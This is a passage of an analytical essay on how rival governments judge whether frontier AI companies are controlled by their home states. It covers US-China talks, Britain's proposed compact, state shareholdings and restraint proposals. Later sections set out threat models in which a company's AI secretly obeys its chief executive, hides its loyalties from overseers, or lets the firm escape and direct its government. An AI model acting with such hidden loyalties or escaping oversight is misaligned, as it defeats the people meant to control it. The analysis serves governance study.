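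Neither announcement of the dialogue mentioned companies. It also left out the outside audits of American firms that Yuyuan Tantian had demanded in August.

Suppose an OpenAI agent breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. A Chinese official could use the incident channel to accuse the United States of an attack or to ask for help with an accident, so the channel's existence is weak evidence of how either government sees the firms. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 even though each thought the other fully controlled its own missiles. But the American official who answers the call would have to ask OpenAI what happened. In the Australian case, the company waited 29 days after recording the breach to tell the victim. The channel will have limited use unless companies also have to inform their own governments quickly.

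Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He did not say who should have that control, so his words could cover a company that has lost control of its model, but they could equally justify the Communist Party's control over Chinese companies.

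Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. He also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such a promise treats AI as a weapon that each state commands. So do the disputes over AI chips and export controls, which remained unresolved after the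 meeting (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

Britain's plan comes closer to treating companies as something for states to restrain together. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

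- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). It plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

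The plan would provide two of the four kinds of help, evidence about incidents and inspection by outsiders. It does not mention limits on development or what to do if a company moves. A promise to deny refuge would also have to include places outside the G20, such as Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building large data centres.

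Burnham took a friendly approach to the companies. Two days before his announcement, he telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and he asked companies to be transparent without threatening them. Britain also wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, although members of parliament want stronger oversight now, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for an agreement protects Britain from acting alone and angering Washington, but it also means Britain is asking other governments to accept duties for developers that it has not yet written into its own law.

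In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks the plan needs both the United States and China. China's public statements are compatible with it, but Trump's opposition to global regulation is a serious obstacle. In the earlier *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If they are right, Britain's draft standards may be most useful as a text that frightened governments could adopt quickly.

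## What could change a government's view of the firm?

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the prime minister helped A if she thought the chance that A controlled the company was below about 45 percent, and raced if she thought it was higher. Evidence about the company could therefore change her policy, but A's officials know this and may arrange some of the evidence.

A foreign official learns most from a sign that a government controlling its company would seldom produce. Suppose a company controlled by its home government would publicly refuse a military request 2 percent of the time, because staging a refusal has serious drawbacks, and an independent company would refuse 20 percent of the time. If the official initially considers control and independence equally likely, seeing a refusal lowers her estimate that the government is in control to about 9 percent. Seeing no refusal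 raises it only to 55 percent, since most independent companies never have occasion to refuse.

### Signs of control and independence

| Sign | Points towards | How easily could someone stage or hide it? | How easily could it change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military contracts | Control | Easy to hide, by classifying them | Either side can end one within months |
| State shareholding | Control | Easy to disguise through funds | The state can buy or sell quickly |
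| Legal powers to compel | Control | Laws are public, but orders may be secret | Repeal is slow, emergency use is fast |
| Customers barred by nationality | Control | Easy to announce, hard to check | Within a day |
| Refusals that cost the firm money | Independence | Expensive to stage | The firm can give in, or the state can replace its managers |
| Lawsuits against the state | Independence | Cheap to file, hard to stage through to a ruling | The two sides can settle |
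| Foreign shareholders | Independence | Easy, by selling a few shares without votes | The host can limit votes or force a sale |
| Data centres and staff abroad | Independence | Hard, because they are visible and expensive | Slow to move, but quick to disconnect |

A's government usually has more reason to hide its control of the firm than to fake it, unless it wants to frighten B. So B learns little if its spies find no military contract. If they do find one, it shows that the firm is willing to sell, but not that it has to obey. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but Anthropic's contract did not force it to accept new terms the next year.

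The American government has considerable power over companies that won't sell to it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes the tools the government uses on defence contractors. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make companies put government orders first and disclose what they are able to produce. It also places its own staff in contractors' plants and can block foreign investors or restrict their votes. Many governments have similar emergency powers, so the prime minister would learn more from how A has used its powers than from reading its laws.

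A firm may ban foreign customers by its own choice or because its home government ordered it to, and a customer who loses access might not be able to tell which. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in 2025 without any known government order, and cut off all foreign users in June 2026 because the US government ordered it to.

A refusal that costs the company money is probably the best sign of its independence. Anthropic lost a large customer and spent months in court because it refused the Pentagon's terms, which makes it unlikely that the refusal was staged. But a refusal is evidence only about what the company refused to do, and engineers who won't help A spy on its own citizens may still be willing to help it spy on B's.

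If the company sues A's government, the prime minister can learn about A's courts as well as about the company. A company that never sues may be frightened rather than loyal if A's judges never rule against the government. If they sometimes do, she should watch whether the government obeys a ruling it dislikes.

Data centres abroad are better evidence that a company does business abroad than that it is beyond its home government's reach. The June order made Anthropic switch off two models everywhere, regardless of where the computers were. Foreign staff could resign in protest, though they may not be the people who run the system.

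### Governments as shareholders

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, while Anthropic was staying out. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump had already taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for this plan. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half.

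By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give the US government a 5 percent stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives. Nobody has announced an agreement since.

A US government stake in AI companies would add little to Washington's power over them, but it could change how Washington uses that power. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, warns that a government with shares in an AI company may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, sees the same conflict of interest. He would put the shares in a separate public fund,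 limit or suspend their voting rights, and give the government no special power to direct the content of models' output.

Kalash proposes these rules for any government that owns part of an AI company, mainly to protect its public and keep competition fair. They would also help foreigners tell whether the government is only an investor or also directs the company. But the government would still have an interest in the company's profits, which gives it one more reason to shield it from others. In the earlier example, B became more suspicious when it saw A shield the company.

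China's state investors were buying into DeepSeek in the same months. Until 2026, DeepSeek relied on money from its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), and Liang kept control by contributing 20 billion of it himself, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026) summarises the details from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, supplied about 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in June. If DeepSeek was worth at least as much in October as in June, their October investment bought at most about 8 percent of the company, which is far from a takeover.

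Zhang thinks the Chinese state invests in AI companies to steer them. A national AI fund, launched in 2025 with 60 billion yuan, backs businesses from chip design to applications to make China self-sufficient. In June it was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek, which had already adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's chips. Yet 杨 reports that DeepSeek doubled its October funding round partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive, so the company apparently still wanted American chips.

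None of this should change an American official's mind much. Beijing's legal power over DeepSeek doesn't depend on owning shares, and Huawei alarmed Washington even though it had no declared state shareholder. State investment is also becoming too common to be a clear sign of control. For example, the Indian government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support, according to Kalash.

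### Why independence reassures only in part

Suppose the prime minister has seen the company refuse A's army and thinks there is only a 9 percent chance that A controls it. She still has to consider the next few years, as B's military planners did earlier. If A has a 15 percent chance each year of taking over the company while it is independent, the chance that A will control it within five years is about 60 percent, so she races. The refusal may even have raised the yearly chance, because A has more reason to take over a company that won't sell to it.

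Bostrom thinks AI companies may be easier to seize than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. An AI company with enormous profits would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for destroying other people's jobs. It would therefore have less political support if the government tried to seize it.

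A company that no government could seize would worry B for a different reason, because A couldn't stop it either. B's prime minister would have to rely on the company's good intentions, and she has less experience with the company than with A. B would be most reassured by a company that A could easily stop but could not command. But a government strong enough to stop a company may later learn to command it, so several proposals try to constrain A as well as the company.

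### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles. A government that promises this today still needs allies and trading partners, but may not need them once it has the advantage. Its leaders may also leave office or change their minds, perhaps because domination has become possible.

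They divide costly signals into four types:

- **Sunk costs:** the government pays now, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs:** it pays later or over time, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign military base.
- **Tied hands:** it pays only if it breaks its promise, for example by losing its reputation.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays now but recovers some of the money by keeping its promise, as with a deposit.

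A simplified version of their model shows why sunk costs fail. Suppose A would lose 20 points in a war. Dominating B would be worth 100 points to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained A would give up as many as 20 points to persuade B not to attack. An aggressive A would give up as many as 120, because it would avoid the war and get the chance to dominate B. It would therefore match any sacrifice a restrained A would make, and B would learn nothing. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

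A penalty for breaking the promise can work even though both kinds of government would agree to the penalty. B still can't tell which kind it faces, but if the penalty is at least 100 points, an aggressive A does no better by breaking its word. But it is hard to find a penalty as large as the gains from dominating everyone else. Voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to a rival and won, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that no longer needed them.

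Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit of AI chips. A would keep many of its chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If A attacked, the host country could destroy them. A might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host country at the same time as its main target. The choice of host would matter a great deal. The United Arab Emirates, for example, will house large numbers of American chips, but it depends on Washington's goodwill and might not dare to destroy them.

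They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination difficult or impossible rather than expensive. A could build AI that lacked the necessary abilities, or that refused to help anyone with an attack. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. B would also have to verify that A had no secret system without the restriction. Even then, the restricted AI might invent a weapon that worked without the AI's help, or help build an unrestricted successor.

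Other measures would be possible sooner. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. It could also narrow the rules that let the government hide some weapons programmes and covert operations from most members of Congress.

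Patell and Guest think any one of these would probably be too weak, but several together might be enough. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. Under the earlier attack condition, A only has to reduce the danger below the point at which B would rather fight.

Most of their measures bind the government, although companies build the AI. Besides the reasons described earlier, they point out that contractors also make many of the government's weapons. This is a good reason for a rival to want promises from Washington even if the companies are independent today. But it doesn't address a company that acts alone, which a law about consulting Congress would not restrain. Limits built into chips or models would apply to whoever ran them, but the company writes its own model specification and would have to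 agree to the limits.

### Selling shares to everyone

Bostrom proposes what he calls open global investment, in which people around the world could buy shares in the company or companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country.

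A shareholder with 20 percent of the shares might have far less than 20 percent of the votes. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and would let the company reserve the classes with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. Suppose B owns 20 percent of the company in one-vote shares, the founders own 1 percent in thousand-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares. B then has less than 2 percent of the votes, and the founders have 91 percent.

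B would also have other kinds of influence. It could regulate the company's products at home, lobby A's government and rely on any treaty that protected investors. If the company's charter committed it to a public mission, B could sue it for neglecting that mission. B could also seize any data centres on its own territory if A broke its word.

In return, A would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares, but would keep its power to block unsafe products. On paper, this comes close to an arrangement in which the government can stop the company from doing things but can't tell it what to do.

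However, minority shares would not bind a government determined to seize the company, because A's courts and police would decide what the shares were worth. Even Britain's majority stake in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company did not stop Iran from nationalising its oil, and few countries could punish the United States as Britain punished Iran. Chinese investors would also remember that in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban.

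Bostrom relies more on politics than on law to prevent a seizure. If many rich and influential Americans owned shares, they would resist a seizure that wiped out their wealth. This might work against a greedy government in peacetime, but it would probably work less well in a war, when the government could take control of the AI and let the shareholders keep their dividends.

He also proposes a technical protection. Several countries would hold cryptographic keys, and the company's American data centres would run only while enough of those countries sent regular approval. If nine countries held keys and at least four had to approve, no single country could stop the company, but any six together could. This would give foreigners much more power than shares would, provided that American engineers couldn't disable the approval system. The US government would accept this only if it wanted foreign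 investment very badly.

The proposal's approach to oversight could also frighten rivals. Bostrom expects AI to develop too quickly for ordinary regulation, so he thinks effective oversight may require unusually close ties between the company and its government, perhaps with officials working inside the company. Such ties would look much like state control to a foreign intelligence service.

He accepts that rivals would continue their own AI projects, partly because the United States might refuse to sell them the best models. But he thinks they might hurry less if they expected to share the profits. He compares his plan with nationalisation, which would leave out the 96 percent of people who live outside the United States. The same objection applies to the wealth fund that Washington discussed in June, since its returns would go to Americans.

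### A project run by several democracies

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, starts from a more extreme possibility. If AI rapidly improved itself, the first project to build AGI might gain enough power to become a world government in practice. Forethought doesn't claim to have weighed everything that matters, but argues that this possibility favours a joint project of democratic governments over one run by a private company or a single country.

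A private company's AI would by default answer to its chief executive or board, and company boards have never governed political power. Forethought expects the host government to step in before a company held such power, since the government starts with far more force. But the government might then take over hastily and exclude other countries. In an existing joint project, the other members could resist a government that became authoritarian.

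Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger shares for larger countries. Forethought doesn't want one vote per person because AGI might let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, and the members would have to renegotiate it after a set number of years. The satellite organisation Intelsat did something similar. It began under American domination and later gave other countries more power.

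Forethought proposes giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty, partly because frightened outsiders might steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. But its note doesn't explain what would make the promises credible, so the proposal faces the obstacles that Patell and Guest describe.

The project might be harder for outsiders to resist than a single country would be. Forethought points out that it could include every country in the supply chain for advanced chips, so nobody outside could threaten to withhold them. A Chinese official might see this as a reason to act before the project began. The Soviet Union built a rival system, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries instead of joining Intelsat.

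### What a rival and an ally would get

| Proposal | A rival | An ally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patell and Guest's restraint measures | Less risk of domination, if it believes them | Little protection against losing access, but it might hold the chips |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Profits and a few votes | Profits, perhaps stronger votes, and data centres it could seize |
| Forethought's joint project | Benefits and promises, but no vote | A vote on what the project does |

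An ally mostly fears losing access to the firm's models, and owning shares does little to prevent that. During the June order, a Japanese or Emirati investor in Anthropic would have lost access to the models despite keeping its shares. In a joint project, Washington might have needed its partners' votes to cut off their access, but only if the voting rules gave them enough votes to block the decision.

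A rival mostly fears an attack, so it would gain little from a joint project unless the members restrained one another. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the United States would want to use the project's AI against China. If Washington needed the consent of two partners, and each would independently agree half the time, the chance of an attack would fall to 10 percent. But if Beijing thinks the partners would always do what Washington wants, it still has to plan for a 40 percent chance.

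## Would the view change if the firm outgrew its host state?

No government has yet faced an AI company that its home country could neither command nor stop, and researchers disagree about whether one ever will.

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, for instance to repair software flaws before attackers find them, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. She thinks that once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow so large that competitors' models would be useless against the leader's. If the leader were Claude, we would have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

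As a hypothetical example of how the gap grows, suppose the leading company's research speeds up tenfold today and its nearest competitor's does so three months later. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have in thirty months at its old pace. If B's best company is seven months behind, the leader will have gained almost six years' worth of progress by the time B's company speeds up. Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

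She sees two ways for the leading company to turn this gap into power. It could supply the police and armed forces with AI that secretly obeys its chief executive. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten even the American military.

Forethought considers a private company less likely in practice to become a world government than an AGI project run by one government or several. It argues that the host government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over, or threaten to, once its growing power becomes clear. Forethought only ranks these kinds of project and doesn't say how likely a company is to succeed. Cotra's warning applies mainly to a world of very rapid progress. Both could therefore be right, and they disagree mainly about whether the host would act before it depended on the company.

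### How the premises held up in 2026

Forethought's premise about force has the best evidence. According to Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, the June export controls arrived late on a Friday, and Anthropic had shut off its two strongest models by the next morning, even though it disputed the government's reasons. It reportedly got the controls lifted by agreeing to stronger safeguards and to give officials access to future models before release. States are also much richer than companies. No company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, while the largest national economies earn many times that. But Anthropic needed customers, chips and the protection of the courts, so its obedience is weak evidence of how a company that could do without them would behave.

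The government's ability to watch companies still depends a good deal on what they choose to tell it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A company trying to escape control would have kept this quiet. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings but did not announce a pause.

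Officials do have other sources. Amazon, whose cloud service hosts Anthropic's models, reportedly warned them about the weakness that led to the June order, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Such a warning would be less likely if a dominant company owned all its data centres.

The US government hasn't tried to take over an AI company, so Forethought's premise about seizure is untested. The administration has been reluctant even to regulate. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that President Trump's new force has no statutory authority.

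Courts might not prevent a seizure in wartime. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic during a war. It saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The San Francisco judge who later ruled against the Pentagon was less deferential, calling the government's record for its actions "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In both cases the government had refused to buy from a company, which is much easier to justify than confiscating one.

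Some evidence also supports Cotra's premise about dependence. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that relying solely on one model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August. But Claude was built into several systems, and the department stopped using it only around the beginning of October (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

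Still, the Pentagon could leave its supplier because competitors had good enough models, and Cotra's argument is about a time when no competitor does. The American government needed one night to stop two models and more than seven months to replace one supplier. If AI research sped up tenfold, the government might still stop a company in time, but it would probably be too slow to replace one.

### Four stages

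A company that outgrew its host state might pass through four stages. At first the host could replace it. Later the host would depend on it, then lose the ability to make it obey, and finally take directions from it. A company might also skip a stage or never get beyond the first. The events of 2026 are good evidence about the first stage and some evidence about the second, but everything below about the third and fourth is argument.

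| Stage | What the extension view predicts | What the separate-actor view predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host can replace the firm | The firm gives in, or another domestic firm does the work | The firm refuses and accepts the loss |
| The host depends on the firm | The host's armed forces get the best AI on the host's terms | The firm wins its disputes with the host |
| The firm can defy the host | The firm still carries out orders, and any public quarrel is for show | The host tries to free itself from the firm and looks for help abroad |
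| The firm directs the host | The firm's AI serves the host's long-standing aims | The host keeps resisting |

As long as A can replace the company, B's intelligence service can learn most of what it needs from court records, contracts and press conferences. Both views' predictions came true in 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon and other American companies did the work.

B's prime minister would probably conclude that A can use its AI industry, whatever she thinks of a particular company. Suppose three companies have equally good models and each would independently refuse a certain military request half the time. A would find at least one willing company seven times in eight. If one company pulled far ahead, A would get the best AI only half the time. So as a company becomes dominant, its independence matters more to B, and the prime minister should be less sure that A can use the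 best AI.

### When the host depends on the firm

B's spies might now see the company's engineers working inside A's ministries, more of A's weapons running on the company's models, and regulators treating the company gently. They might see all the same things if A's government controlled the company.

Spies could learn more from a dispute between the firm and A's government, because it would show who gives way. They might look for a penalty that the government announces and then quietly drops, or a contract it signs on terms it had earlier rejected. Fried argues that a supplier gains leverage over the state as AI becomes critical infrastructure, because the supplier can deny or suspend access. But a government that depends on the firm has good reason to settle before anyone notices a dispute.

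Even public events can be hard to interpret. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force the week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A foreign analyst could conclude either that the president was directing the companies or that they were directing him.

A government that depends on an AI firm will sometimes still act against it. In early 2026 the Pentagon relied on a single model, yet the day before the war on Iran began, Trump told agencies to stop using its maker's products. But the Pentagon could eventually buy from another firm.

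B would probably conclude that A controls the company. B could be wrong, since the company might have more power over A than A has over it, but B would be right to worry about A's armed forces, which would have better AI than before.

### When the firm can defy its host

A company may be able to defy its government for years before it does so, and until then spies have little to observe. If the company kept its best AI to itself, B might notice that the company's data centres used far more electricity than its sales could explain. B might also learn that A's ministries were removing the company's software at great expense, or had started to send important orders on paper. A government that controlled the company would have little reason to take such precautions.

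B could try to steal the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that Chinese theft of an American company's model was "quite plausible". B could learn from a stolen copy what the AI could do, but perhaps not whom it obeyed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that secret loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially if the AI project is far ahead of its overseers technologically. B's intelligence service would probably be further behind the firm than A's regulators would be.

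The host state could order the company to switch off its strongest model for one day each year while foreign inspectors watched, but compliance would be weak evidence of control. A refusal would show everyone that the state had trouble controlling the company. However, a company that had secretly outgrown the state would probably comply, since it would lose only a day's business and would seem harmless.

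Cotra proposes that companies should have to sell any model they use internally and should train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with someone outside the company checking both. If foreigners could buy the models, B could see how far ahead the company was, though the June order suggests that Washington might exclude foreign buyers. Training the models to obey the law would protect A more than B, because it would stop the chief executive from misusing the AI, but whoever writes A's laws could still turn it against B.

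At this stage, B's analysts would probably disagree with one another. If A asked B for help, that would be important evidence for the separate-actor view, although some analysts would suspect that A was trying to trick B into slowing down its own AI.

### Noticing too late

Suppose B needs six months to notice a change, agree on what it means and persuade its ministers to act. If each stage lasts two years, B's policy is out of date a quarter of the time. If each lasts six months, its policy is always one stage behind. B would offer to help A restrain the company just as the company began to direct A's government.

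The six-month figure is invented but plausible. VandeHei reports that the administration and the AI companies had been discussing encryption privately since the summer. The public learned about it in December, though foreign spies may have known sooner.

Observers can misjudge even a published rule. Trump's executive order of June 2026 made it voluntary for companies to give the government their newest models before release, but Fried writes that it requires them to. The Cairo Review notes, though, that several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access anyway. B has to learn about the informal expectation as well as the law, and VandeHei likens the NSA's dealings with the companies to a secret regulatory regime.

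A's government could be just as slow. Forethought expects it to step in when the company's growing power becomes clear. If progress is fast enough, that may not happen until the company is too strong to seize.

### If the host seizes the firm

The Cairo Review expects Washington to increase its control over AI companies gradually, first by demanding more information, then by restricting who may use risky models, then by drawing the companies into classified work. Outright nationalisation would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. Possible triggers include a model too dangerous for general release and an army that depends on an AI model. Both are also part of Cotra's argument, so the host would have most reason to seize the company just as that was becoming difficult.

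A successful seizure would confirm the extension view, and B would be right to accept it, because A would now have the AI. The earlier condition for an attack shows what this does to the danger B faces. As before, p is the chance that A already controls the company, a the chance that A would turn aggressive, and b the chance that a separate company would try to dominate B. The danger is

- before the seizure: p × a + (1 − p) × b
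- after the seizure: a

so the seizure changes it by (1 − p)(a − b).

The seizure makes B safer only if B fears the company more than it fears A, so that b is larger than a. With p at 0.3, a at 0.4 and b at 0.1, the seizure raises the danger from 0.19 to 0.4. In the earlier example B attacked when the danger was above 0.2, so the seizure would cause an attack that B would not otherwise have made. If b is 0.6, the seizure lowers the danger from 0.54 to 0.4, but B still attacks.

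B might be most tempted to strike while A's soldiers were still entering the data centres, before A's officials had learned to run the system. A could try to warn B beforehand that it only meant to stop the company. But A would have to hide its plan from the company, which can break into most computers, so it couldn't safely send the warning by ordinary channels.

These steps are argument, but there is some evidence of how a rival would interpret a seizure. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see proof of state power in Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon and its engineers' work at the NSA. They conclude that Washington won't let a private company's values override national security. Analysts who draw that conclusion from a company's refusal would surely draw it from a nationalisation.

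A government could also take over an AI company for reasons unrelated to dominance. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) describes a proposal by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders to consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove commercially unviable. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the American left to expropriate AI companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state. So before B treats a nationalisation as an emergency, it should find out whether the company was winning or going bankrupt.

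B should also find out whether the firm's engineers stayed after a seizure. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has held back from nationalising its AI companies partly because a company that lost its best researchers could fall behind. If the engineers resigned, A might own a powerful model that it couldn't improve. B would have less reason to attack, provided it learned this in time.

### When the firm directs its host

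Companies have dominated weak governments before. In 1911 the American banana trader Samuel Zemurray financed an invasion of Honduras that helped return a friendly former president to power, and the new government gave him generous concessions. But Honduras was not Zemurray's home country and was far weaker than any country that leads in AI, and no company has captured a nuclear-armed state this way.

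Capture might also put one person in charge of both the company and the country. Forethought thinks a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them. B's intelligence service would then need to know about a few people inside the company, and its usual experts on A's politics might be little help.

Signs that the company controlled A would be hard to distinguish from successful lobbying. Officials who had opposed the company might lose their jobs, and A's diplomats might use their influence on its behalf. It would be better evidence if A did something that hurt itself badly and helped only the company, such as abandoning an old ally that had tried to regulate the company. Neither view predicts this, because the company would serve A under the extension view, and A would resist the company under the separate-actor view.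 B would probably decide that A controlled the company, since A's ministers would still be signing the orders.

This mistake might not matter much for B's immediate defences. B needs safer software, backup systems for its hospitals and power grid, and its own AI, whether the danger comes from A or from the company.

The mistake matters more when B tries to influence A or the company. If B shared intelligence with A to help it restrain the company, the company would read it. A treaty with A would last only as long as the company found it useful. Trade sanctions would hurt A's voters, who no longer make the decisions. Even a threat of military retaliation against A's cities might not deter executives who care mainly about their data centres.

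B could look for people in A who still had some power to resist, such as judges, state governors, army officers or the company's own engineers. But secretly helping them would be interfering in A's politics, and if the help were discovered, the company could present itself as the nation's defender. B's safest partners would be other foreign governments. Together they could withhold chips and close their markets to the company, but they would have no control over A's police, courts and electricity supply.
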